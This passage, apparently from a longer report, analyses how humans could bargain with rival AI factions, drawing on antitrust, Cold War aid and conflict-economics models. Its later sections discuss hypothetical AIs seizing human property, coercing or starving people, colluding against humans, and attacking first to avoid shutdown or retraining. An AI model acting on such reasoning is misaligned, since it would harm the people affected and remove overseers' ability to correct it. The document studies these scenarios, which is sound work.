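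Snyder's main example comes from a textbook by Scherer and Ross. In 1955 and 1956, five makers of the antibiotic tetracycline all charged the US Veterans Administration $19.1884 per 100-capsule bottle on orders of up to 30,000 bottles. Then a military purchasing agency asked for 94,000 bottles. Two makers kept to the old price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11. Scherer and Ross chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often large orders break cartels.

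### Size and the ability to switch

In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, Ellison and Snyder (2010) tested the theory on nearly all prescription antibiotics sold in the United States between 1992 and 1996. They compared the prices manufacturers charged drugstore chains and independent drugstores, and then compared drugstores with hospitals.

The two kinds of drugstore differ in size but have the same ability to switch between competing drugs. If a customer brings in a prescription for a patented drug, the store has to supply that drug, even if a rival manufacturer's drug would work as well. A hospital can tell its doctors to prescribe the rival drug instead, so it can credibly threaten to stop buying the first one.

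| Type of antibiotic | Price to chains, compared with independents | Price to hospitals, compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Patented | No clear difference | 8% lower |
| Original brand after the patent expired | 0.3% lower | 33% lower |
| Generic with one manufacturer | 1.7% lower | 15% lower |
| Generic with several manufacturers | No clear difference | 15% lower |

(These percentages are approximations based on logarithms, which overstate large discounts. The 33% is really about 28%.)

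The chains' size saved them almost nothing. They got no discount where a patent gave the manufacturer a monopoly. Where several manufacturers sold the same generic drug, competition had probably already brought the price close to cost, which left little for a large buyer to gain. Size should help most when a few sellers could compete but don't, as would be the case with a handful of AI factions. Even when drug manufacturers were in that position, the chains saved less than 2%.

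The hospitals' much larger discounts support the idea that switching matters more, but they are weaker evidence than the drugstore comparison, because Ellison and Snyder had no data on the hospitals' size and hospitals differ from drugstores in other ways. Similarly, a British study they cite found that large grocers got discounts on store-brand goods, which many suppliers can make, but not on the suppliers' own brands.

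A human bloc would therefore need to have rival factions to choose from and be willing to turn one away. This could be unpopular with its members. Ellison and Snyder note that patients dislike insurers' limits on their choice of drugs and doctors, and people might object just as much if their bloc made them give up the AI system they preferred.

### What a second offer is worth

Suppose humans own a site for a power plant, and selling it to faction A would create gains worth 100. If neither side has anyone else to deal with, an equal split gives humans 50. Now suppose faction B could also use the site and would create gains of 90. B would pay up to 90 for the site, so A has to offer at least 90 to get it. If the factions merge, humans are back to 50. The same happens if B agrees not to bid. A could pay B up to 40 for that agreement, because A's share would rise from 10 to 50.

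A weak rival doesn't help humans in this way. If a deal with B were worth only 30, B's best offer would be less than the 50 humans already get from A, so A could ignore it.

Humans may also have to compete with each other. If two villages each own a suitable site and A needs only one, A can play them against each other until the price is close to the least they would accept, as William Henry Harrison did with the Delaware and the Piankashaw. If that minimum is close to zero, the villages get almost nothing by bargaining separately, but as a bloc they could get 50 and take 25 each.

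### Tipping the balance between two factions

Humans might also sell their support. Suppose faction A has a strength of 49, faction B has 48 and humans have 3, and any coalition with at least 51 wins control of some resource. The Shapley–Shubik index measures each member's power by how often it brings a coalition up to the winning total when members join one at a time, in every possible order. Here any two members are enough, so the second to join is always decisive. Each member is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power.

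| Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of humans | A's power | B's power | Humans' power |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 49 | 48 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 50 | 47 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 52 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Humans are equally strong in every row, but a small shift in the factions' relative strength takes away all their power. Growth could cause such a shift. If both factions start as in the first row and grow by 10% a year while humans stay at 3, the gap between the factions widens from 1 to more than 3 within 12 years, and A can then win alone. If the factions double every year, this happens in two years.

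Conflicts also don't usually have a fixed number of votes that guarantees victory. In the contest model from the section on bystanders, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A would win 52% of the time with humans on its side and 49% with humans on B's side, so for a prize worth 100, human support would be worth only 3 to A. It would be worth close to 100 only if the slightly stronger side almost always won. But the factions would also spend the most on fighting under those conditions, so humans would be valuable allies just when being a bystander was most dangerous.

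The two factions also have 97 of the 100 points between them, so they don't need humans if they can agree. They could probably negotiate with each other faster than either could with humans. And a faction might attack people for helping its rival.

### Weak states between rival powers

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both paid weaker countries for their support. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) studies countries that belonged to neither bloc from 1955 to 1985. Loans and grants from the two powers averaged more than 2% of recipients' GDP, and many countries took money from both. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, courted both sides and got the Soviet Union to finance the Aswan Dam. The Americans then paid to move the ancient temples at Abu Simbel, which the dam's reservoir would have flooded.

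In Meyer and Wesseler's model, a country's alignment a runs from 0, full support for the Soviet Union, to 1, full support for the United States. Each power chooses its payment c so that

c = βva(1 − a),

where v is what it would be worth to that power to move the country from one extreme to the other, and β measures how strongly payments affect alignment. The payment is largest when a is 0.5. For example, if v is 1,000 and β is 0.04, a power pays 10 to a country in the middle but 3.6 to one at 0.9. The records fit this pattern. Payments were largest where the two powers could do similar damage to a country's trade, and small in Latin America, where the United States dominated.

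A second power also protected countries from threats. In the model, if the United States threatened to cut off trade with a country for moving toward the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union could do as much damage to that country for moving toward the United States, the threats canceled out. The armed factions in the last section were different because a town can pay several of them. A country can't as easily support both sides in a conflict, so rival threats over its support pull in opposite directions.

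The weaker countries seem to have given up little for the money. Doubling American aid moved a country by only about 1% of the distance between a neutral country and the average NATO member. But the bargain was still far from the one in the power plant example, where humans get at least 90 of the 100. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that the influence the United States bought was worth about five times what it paid. (They infer this value from how much the powers chose to spend, so it depends on the model being right.)

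Other models, such as the one in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Competition and Collaboration in Aid-for-Policy Deals* (2016), assume that each power makes an offer that it can withdraw if the country sides with its rival. Meyer and Wesseler point out that only one side ends up paying in standard models of this kind, whereas many countries took payments from both powers. They get a better match by having each country make a series of decisions and sell some to each side. A human bloc might do the same, for example by selling land to one faction and labor to the other.

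### What happened to aid when the rivalry ended

If rivalry drove the payments, they should have fallen after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, its main donors gave $60.8 billion in 1992, or 0.33% of their national income. By 1996 aid had fallen 16% after inflation, to 0.25% of income, as reported in the Group of 77's *Western donors continue aid cuts to developing nations, says OECDC*. In 2000 it was 0.22%, according to the OECD's *ODA Steady in 2000; Other Flows Decline* (2001).

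Donors may have had other reasons to cut aid in the 1990s, such as budget deficits. Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, therefore compared the aid budgets of 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997 with military spending in the Eastern bloc. Aid rose and fell with that spending in the 1970s and 1980s, even after they accounted for donors' incomes, but there was no connection in the 1990s. Budget deficits and unemployment had no clear effect on aid. Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden did not follow the Cold War pattern, so some donors apparently gave for other reasons.

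The evidence on who lost aid is weaker. If the Cold War explained the payments, countries with strategic value should have lost the most when it ended, but the 2007 version of Boschini and Olofsgård's study found no robust effect of this kind. Much of the fall in 1996 also came from Japan, which cut its aid by a quarter.

In 2025, international aid fell by 23.1% after inflation to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop on record, according to DevelopmentAid's *International aid fell sharply in 2025, says OECD* (2026). American aid fell by 56.9%, according to African Business' *OECD data shows brutal drop in development assistance* (2026), even though the United States and China were competing for influence in many of the countries that lost it. A rival may decide that support isn't worth buying, or that threats are cheaper.

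Meyer and Wesseler used their model to predict how China would respond to the closure of the American aid agency USAID. In most countries, the model predicts that China would spend less because nobody would be bidding against it, just as faction A would spend less if B dropped out. The exceptions, where China would spend more, are mostly countries it could win over from the United States, for example in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

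Studies of actual aid disagree about how directly Western donors and China compete. Röthel (2025), in *Geopolitics and Subnational Aid Allocation*, found that the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom were more likely to fund projects in regions where China already had projects. *Racing for Influence* finds that American and Chinese aid usually avoid each other, except in democracies, where a change of government gives both countries a chance to win over new leaders. Donors still seem to find it hard to act as a cartel. Fuchs, Nunnenkamp and Öhler (2013), in *Why Donors of Foreign Aid Do Not Coordinate*, attribute this to competition for export markets, and found weaker evidence that competition for political support has the same effect.

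### Who would sell out the bloc

The leaders who negotiated these deals did not always share the proceeds. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) argues that trading policy concessions for aid benefits the leaders on both sides but harms the recipient country's citizens.

Suppose a concession would cost each of a country's 1,000 citizens 1 unit. A leader who stays in power with the support of 50 people has to compensate only those 50, so an offer of 100 units leaves another 50 to keep. A leader who needs 500 supporters would need 500 units to compensate them and would have to turn the offer down. The concession would cost citizens 1,000 units in total under either leader. Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) summarizes the same argument and adds that donors look for the cheapest deals, which leads them to leaders who answer to few people. AI factions would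 have the same reason to prefer a bloc whose leaders could ignore most of its members. Requiring every member to vote on a deal would make the bloc harder to buy, but also slower to negotiate.

Ordinary members could defect too. In the example of the two villages, each gets 25 if they bargain together. If one secretly offers its site for 30, it gets 5 more, faction A saves 20, and the other village gets nothing. Unions and cartels face this problem, and a faction that could read people's messages would know which members to approach.

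Rivals can also split a group by backing different parts of it. *Geopolitics and the Aiding of Political Violence* (Ahmed, 2016) discusses Angola, where the superpowers supported opposing sides in a civil war. It also links American aid to civil conflict after the Cold War, so the damage could outlast the rivalry. If two AI factions wanted the support of the same human bloc, they might likewise split it into two opposing armies.

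### What a bloc could withhold, and for how long

A bloc's refusal matters only as much as the loss it causes. Suppose the workers who run a faction's power stations produce 5 units of value a month for it. If the faction needs eight months to replace them with machines, it could lose 40 units in a strike, plus the cost of the machines. If it needs one month, it loses only 5 units plus that cost. A strike may also persuade the faction to build the machines sooner.

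Land and minerals should keep their value longer than labor. Legal permission should keep its value only as long as courts can enforce it. Support in a conflict could be worth a lot for a short time, but nothing once one side has won or the factions no longer benefit from human help.

This gives humans a reason to bargain early and ask for payments that continue after their strength is gone. But a faction may stop paying. Suppose humans help A defeat B in return for 20 a year. While B survives, A has to keep its promise or risk losing its allies to B. After B's defeat, A saves 20 a year by breaking the promise, and humans have no other faction to turn to. They could avoid this by selling their support one year at a time and never letting either side win, but an endless contest would keep harming bystanders.

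Humans could instead ask for the whole payment in advance. A would then have to trust them to keep their side of the deal. Cold War donors had trouble enforcing such deals because a recipient could always turn to the other power. Even if A agreed, humans would benefit only if A couldn't later take the payment back.

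## When taking is cheaper than buying

In the power plant example, faction A had to pay at least 90 for the site because faction B would have bid up to that much. This assumes that neither faction could occupy the site without paying. The earlier results about market prices and wages all also assume that the strong have to pay.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that standard economic models take perfect and costless protection of property for granted. Economists seldom state this assumption, although some early economists knew well that property could be insecure. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into "war", in which people act without the consent of those they affect, and "contract", in which they act with it. Later economists developed a detailed theory of contract and mostly left war to political scientists.

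### Efficiency in the jungle

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein 2007) describes an economy without property rights that otherwise resembles the textbook market as closely as possible. It has a fixed stock of goods and people with given tastes. The people are strictly ranked by strength, and anyone can take whatever a weaker person holds without losing anything by it. In equilibrium, nobody wants anything that a weaker person has. Such a division always exists, because the strongest person can choose first, the second strongest can choose from what remains, and so on.

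Suppose faction A, faction B and a village each need one of three sites, and all prefer the valley to the coast and the coast to the desert. A takes the valley, B takes the coast, and the village gets the desert, even if it has always lived in the valley.

Economists call a division efficient if no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The village would gain by moving to the coast, but B would lose, so this division is efficient. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such divisions are efficient for any number of people and goods, under standard assumptions about tastes. The strongest person has the best available bundle, so a change that harms nobody must keep that bundle the same. The same reasoning then applies to the second strongest person and to everyone below.

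If the village owned the valley and the factions had to respect that, the village would stay there, and this division would be efficient too. So efficiency gives no reason to prefer buying to taking. Rubinstein presents the model as the first lecture at an imaginary University of the Jungle, whose economists praise coercion with the same theorems that real economists use to praise markets. Without favoring the jungle, he argues that a market's outcome is only as acceptable as the distribution of wealth it starts from, just as the jungle's outcome depends on who is strong.

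The weak get something in this model only because there is a limit to what the strong can consume. Without that limit, as Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge, the strongest person would take everything. A faction that could always use more land would not leave the village even the desert. That outcome would also be efficient, since the village could gain only if the faction lost something.

The goods in the jungle also exist from the start. If somebody has to produce them, the result may not be efficient, because the strong can choose production methods without considering anyone else. For example, a faction with two equally good ways to cool its machines might pick the one that drains the village's well.

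### Producing or fighting

People in the jungle spend nothing on taking things or guarding them. Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas, Herschel Grossman and others have studied models in which each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, present a standard version. Two sides have resources R₁ and R₂, spend G₁ and G₂ of them on weapons, and produce with the rest. Everything they produce goes into a pool of

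(R₁ − G₁) + (R₂ − G₂),

and the first side's share of the pool is

G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ),

where m measures how much an advantage in weapons counts. This resembles the contest model from the section on bystanders, except that the prize shrinks as the two sides arm.

Another unit of weapons raises a side's share but takes a unit out of the pool. If both sides have the same resources R, each spends

G = mR/(m + 1)

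on weapons and ends up with R/(m + 1). When m is 1 and each side has 100, each spends 50 on weapons and gets 50, although both would have had 100 if neither had armed. They lose this much even if they never fight, because each needs its weapons to claim half the pool in a peaceful settlement.

The weaker side can do surprisingly well. If one side starts with 140 and the other with 60, each still puts 50 into weapons and gets 50 from the pool. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. A side can also end up with a smaller share because it is better at production. If the first side produces four times as much as the second from the same resources, it gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into weapons. It therefore puts half as much into weapons as the second side and gets a third of the pool.

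These results assume that a unit of weapons is equally effective whoever uses it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a version of the share formula in which one side's weapons are better. Suppose a faction and a group of humans have 100 each, m is 1, and a unit of the faction's weapons counts as much as 100 units of the humans'. The humans then spend about 91 on weapons and end up with 9, while the faction spends 9 and ends up with 91.

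Weak owners do better where defense is easier than attack. Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* models two equally strong owners who divide their time among producing, guarding their own property and attacking the other's. Each keeps a share 1/(1 + θ) of their original property, where θ is the effectiveness of attacking relative to defending. If attacking is a quarter as effective as defending, each keeps 80%.

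Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, show that property can be fully secure, with nobody spending anything on offensive weapons. Grossman explains that this can happen when an owner builds defenses before anyone decides whether to attack. But θ, the effectiveness of weapons against defenses, has to be small enough for the defenses to deter attackers, and it would be large if AI factions had far better weapons than humans.

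### The most a weak owner can charge

A faction that wants something from a poorly defended owner can compare the price with the cost of taking it. Suppose a mine is worth v to the faction. An attempt to seize it costs c and succeeds with probability q. With probability r others punish the faction, which costs it K whether or not the attempt succeeds. Seizing the mine is then worth

qv − c − rK

on average, while buying it at a price p is worth v − p. The faction buys only if that is at least as good, so the price can be no higher than

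(1 − q)v + c + rK.

The table gives this ceiling when v is 100, q is 0.95, c is 2 and K is 50.

| Chance of punishment | From the risk of failure, (1 − q)v | From the cost of seizure, c | From punishment, rK | Highest price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Suppose the mine is worth 60 to its owners, so in an ordinary market they would refuse any lower price. Refusing here leaves them a 5% chance of keeping the mine, a chance worth 3 to them, so they might accept as little as 3. With a 10% chance of punishment, they can't get more than 12. Both sides prefer the sale to a seizure, but the owners end up at least 48 worse off than if the faction had never come.

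Owners also gain little when their property becomes more valuable. If v doubles to 200, the highest price in the middle row rises only from 12 to 17. The extra value can attract attackers. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a model in which two groups contest oil-producing land and spend on weapons in proportion to the world price of oil.

As a faction's advantage grows, q approaches 1 and c approaches 0, until only fear of punishment protects the owner. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human-level power. He writes that such models don't apply to dramatically stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

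American purchases of Native land fit the formula fairly well. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, used the treaties to test a theory of force and concluded that the US government used its military superiority to lower the price. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modeled the choice between fighting over land and negotiating for it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they argued that the choice depended on the relative costs, so better weapons on one side made violence more likely.

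Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties with Native Americans far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The United States had created a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s, so settlers no longer had to do most of the fighting themselves, and c fell for them. The timing alone doesn't prove the army caused the change, because the number of settlers was also growing quickly.

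### Rivals who bid and rivals who punish

Suppose both factions could seize the power plant site, with the same 10% chance of punishment as in the middle row of the table. Faction A, which values the site at 100, would pay at most 12. Faction B, which values it at 90, would pay at most 11.5. Bidding between them would push the price to about 12, instead of the 90 it would reach if neither could seize the site. Competition can't push the price higher because each faction would rather seize the site than pay more than its maximum.

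If a rival punishes theft, it raises the highest price owners can get. Increasing the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.9 more than quadruples that price. The punishment also has to be severe. Even if it were certain, a penalty K of 50 would allow a price of only 57, and a price of 90 would require a K of at least 83. Rivalry therefore protects human property only if some faction is strong enough to punish a thief and has a reason to, and it is uncertain whether AI factions would have such a reason when the victims were human.

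Factions can remove this protection by agreeing not to interfere with one another's treatment of humans. If they do, r falls to zero, and an owner who could have charged 52 can charge only 7. If they also share weapons, q rises and c falls. If the factions instead agree to punish theft, perhaps because each fears that a successful thief would become too strong, the ceiling rises.

### Seizing property to keep it from a rival

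A faction may want something mainly so that its rival can't have it. Suppose a village controls a mountain pass that is useless to A, but B could use it to cause A a loss of d. If A expects B to get the pass otherwise, seizing it is worth

qd − c − rK

to A. With a 10% chance of punishment, seizure pays once d is more than about 7.4. With a 90% chance, it pays once d is more than about 49.5. If A had no rival, it would have no reason to go near the village.

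The village could profit by selling A the pass. But A might not trust the villagers to keep B out, or might not have time to negotiate if B's forces were already on the way. A could also block the pass instead of holding it, which may take fewer resources and would leave the village with nothing to sell. In 1807, for example, Britain bombarded Copenhagen and seized neutral Denmark's fleet to keep it from Napoleon.

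Patience can make such attacks more likely. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a side that cares a lot about the future may fight even when a settlement would be better in the short run, because winning now would improve its position for a long time. If the factions could agree not to use the pass, and each could check that the other kept its word, they would have no reason to attack the village over it.

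### Robbing people and forcing them to work

A faction that only wants a mine has no use for the owners after seizing it. Killing them leaves the ore intact and removes people who might try to retake the mine or help a rival. A faction that needs people's work or cooperation has more reason to keep them alive, and may also find it harder to get what it wants by force.

Stolen copper conducts electricity as well as purchased copper, but forced labor can lose value because workers may do careless work, hide what they know or run away. Forced consent can lose value too, because a court may cancel a contract signed at gunpoint, and allies who joined under threat may desert.

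If only a share s of the value survives coercion, the highest price becomes

(1 − qs)v + c + rK.

With a 10% chance of punishment, the owner of copper worth 100 can still charge at most 12, because copper keeps all its value when someone takes it (s = 1). A worker whose labor would lose half its value under coercion can charge up to 59.5.

How much is lost by forcing people to work is partly a historical question, since employers coerced most workers for most of human history. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on "guns", meaning guards, weapons and any other means of coercion. A worker who refuses the job gets ū − g, where ū is what the worker could get elsewhere and g is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker leaves. The employer pays a wage when the work succeeds and may punish failure.

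Each extra unit of threatened harm lets the employer cut the wage by one unit. The employer saves more this way when the worker tries harder, because the work then succeeds more often and the wage would be owed more often. Coercion and effort therefore rise together in the model. This fits the historians Fogel and Engerman's finding that enslaved workers in the US South were highly productive. But contrary to their view that slavery was efficient, coercion in the model always leaves the worker and employer worse off in total. The worker always loses the full g, while the employer saves on wages only when the work succeeds and also has to pay for the guns.

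For work that mainly takes effort, then, s might be close to 1, with guards as part of the cost c. Skilled work is different because workers in the model avoid learning skills that would make them more useful to their employer, who would then coerce them more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this helps explain why forced labor has been common in low-skilled work and rarer in work that needs care. Some galleys, for instance, used free rowers because a better arrangement of the oars required skill.

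Better opportunities elsewhere reduce coercion, but employers in the model don't compete to attract coerced workers, so rivals help only if workers can escape to them. Let γ be the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer, ũ the wage in free work and G the usual level of coercion. Then

ū = ũ − γG/(1 − γ).

If ũ is 50 and G is 10, a worker's prospects elsewhere are worth 47.5 when γ is 0.2 but only 10 when it is 0.8. Rival AI factions could lower γ by hiring runaways as free workers, while a pact to return them would raise it.

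Competition between slave buyers makes the enslaved worse off. The most productive employers outbid the others for workers, and they also use the most coercion. Their higher bids go to the previous owner instead of the worker. This result assumes that the extra output doesn't lower the price of what the workers produce.

AI factions that could watch people constantly would need fewer guards, and in the model, cheaper coercion leads to more of it. But a faction with cheap machines would have little reason to force people to work or to hire them.

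## Whether rival AI systems would respect human property

A weak owner can charge more when a thief is likely to be punished, as the price formula in the last section showed. The AI factions in this scenario have no affection for human owners, so they would punish a thief only for reasons of their own. Several writers think they would have such reasons, because AIs that trade and invest would need property law to deal with one another, and the same law might protect humans.

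### Humans as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after attending a workshop where most people thought it very important for future robots, his word for AIs of every kind, to have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expected them to look for a place where they could find work, buy cheap goods and not fear robbery, and to care much less about how the locals answered surveys on values.

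He thought people should judge robots in the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, the two can work together under a law that both accept. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, they would be like retirees who live on their savings and are choosing where to live. Humans would need robots to respect their property, and even a small share of a very rich economy could support them comfortably.

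The argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. A retiree abroad is safe from robbery partly because the locals rely on the same courts. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which older generations could use to save for later and to pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. Once these contracts were deeply rooted in legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them, because other contracts might then lose their force too.

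### Why each AI might fear being next

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post whose author at first doubted Hanson's claim, explains how this could happen. Suppose no member of a group is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition robs everyone else. Law prevents this if the members commit in advance to side with the victim. Anyone planning to rob a minority then has to persuade a majority to change sides at the same time, and each member they approach might report them.

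This protection is much weaker with a few factions than with many. Suppose each faction that hears of a plot has a 20% chance of reporting it. Among five equally strong factions, a plotter needs two partners, and the plot stays secret 64% of the time. Among 101 factions, the plotter needs 50 partners, and the chance of secrecy falls to about one in 70,000.

The post also gives a reason why members might refuse to join a plot that was sure to succeed. Once a majority has robbed one minority, the next robbery will be easier to organize, and today's robbers could be its victims. This fear is central to Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion, or about $20 billion for each of the other 49 states. They could amend the Constitution to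 take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the reason, but the main reason is that every other owner would then worry about being next. People who expect to lose what they own also work and invest less, which would leave the robbers with less to buy.

Assadi doesn't think this logic depends on human nature. Hunter-gatherers forced good hunters to share their kills, and sometimes murdered those who refused, so respect for private property is probably not an ancient instinct. He sees respecting property as a convention that people keep because they would lose too much by dropping it. AIs with very different minds could keep it for the same reason.

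How much fear it would take to stop a robbery depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share h of all property and n equal factions own the rest, so each faction has (1 − h)/n. If the factions rob the humans and divide the proceeds equally, each has 1/n. But the robbery also sets a precedent, which adds a probability f that a faction will later lose everything. Leaving aside the cost of the robbery itself, it pays if

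(1 − f)/n > (1 − h)/n,

which means that f is smaller than h. If humans own 1% of everything, an added risk of 2% is enough to deter the factions. If humans own 90%, the added risk has to exceed 90%.

Economic damage works in the same way. If humans owned 90% of all wealth and robbing them destroyed 80% of the total, each AI faction would still end up with twice what it had. AIs would have the least to fear from a precedent at first, when humans own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to earn high wages, invest them and eventually own most property legally. By this reasoning, the greatest danger would come if AIs became strong enough to rob humans before they had much property of their own.

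Assadi's main evidence that expropriation damages an economy comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops from 1918 to 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war must have caused part of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took farms and factories from the people running them, and taking property from owners who do no work might disrupt production much less.

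### Three other rules AIs might adopt

Assadi argues that AIs would keep the existing property system only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another. *The case for AI property rights* considers three alternatives.

One possibility is that only a single superintelligence has property rights. It would have no trading partners to frighten off, so it would lose very little by robbing humans. Assadi thinks this would require an AI that improved its own software so fast that it left every rival behind. In his model, that depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. He thinks r in recent years was about as likely to be above 1 as below. But researchers in those years had growing supplies of chips and data, which an AI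 improving itself within a few months would not have. He puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5–10%, though he admits that the estimates of r are extremely noisy.

If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven. A system that can solve olympiad mathematics may still be unable to change a light bulb, so AIs and humans would have reasons to work together for some time. By the time AIs no longer needed human labor, they would already depend on a property system inherited from humans.

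Another possible rule would protect only those with a superhuman ability to coordinate. Assadi replies that even very capable AIs would have trouble trusting one another, for the reasons given in the section on collusion. He also points out that large differences in sophistication seldom lead to robbery among people who share a legal system. For example, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he has none of its software or legal expertise.

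The last rule would protect only AIs' property. Assadi asks why the world would split between AIs and humans when so many mixed coalitions are possible. He thinks the most likely cause of such a split would be humans denying AIs any rights, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. He therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages and own property. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips could buy them with its wages, and it would lose its savings if a revolt failed.

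### Peace through repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They consider a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Under current law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to shut down or retrain an AI with unwanted goals. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to attack sooner. The article represents the choice with these payoffs:

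| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise not to delete AIs might not be enough to prevent the fight. Suppose humans go on exploiting AIs but guarantee them 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AIs need at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000. The AIs might also expect humans to break a promise they would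 gain by breaking.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. A sale can be a prisoner's dilemma too, since the buyer would like to take the goods without paying and the seller would like to take the money without delivering. Courts solve this by making whoever cheats pay damages. They could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in return for computing time, but not a treaty against mutual destruction, because a successful attacker would destroy the courts too. In the model, each side gets 3 from every honest trade, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

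This calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that peace needs more trades, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth only δ times as much as the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI would then have to value gains a year away at no less than about 80% of today's if it traded once a day, or about 97% if it traded once a week.

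Trade makes peace possible in this model, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If all future trade is worth 6,000, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The article cites evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers let them trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. Both sides had something to offer in these cases, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if humans have nothing AIs want. They also acknowledge that selling resources protects humans only until the resources are gone.

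Human labor would therefore have to keep its value. In one thought experiment, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as it can. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses energy it needs, and it would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

Assadi's argument would apply even if humans did no work and lived entirely on rent and dividends, because robbing them would still alarm other owners. But it requires several AIs that worry about each other, whereas Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AIs as a single player. His argument, unlike theirs, would therefore give humans a reason to prefer rival factions to a single AI.

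### A law for AIs only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon, reject the idea that AIs would need to respect human property to protect their own. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they point out that someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. In the same way, an AI could watch another AI rob humans without fearing for its own property. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings without having to treat most of the Earth as belonging to humans.

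They also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and lets them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They are confident that the humans in the city would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end.

The formula above supports them on this point, because humans would have a lot to gain by robbing mice that owned most of a city. If the mice owned only 1% of it, robbing them might not be worth even a small risk to everybody else's property. Assadi expects humans, who are the mice in this analogy, to move from the first position to the second without violence by becoming a small part of a much larger economy, but they would have to survive the years in between.

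Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds. If an AI could verify that another AI would rob humans but never other AIs, the robbery would set no precedent, and f would be close to zero. Assadi thinks neural networks are too opaque for this. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs could read them, while humans would be unable to tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Nobody can test either prediction yet, but the inspection wouldn't have to be perfect. If humans owned 10% of everything, inspection would only need to keep the added risk to each AI below 10%.

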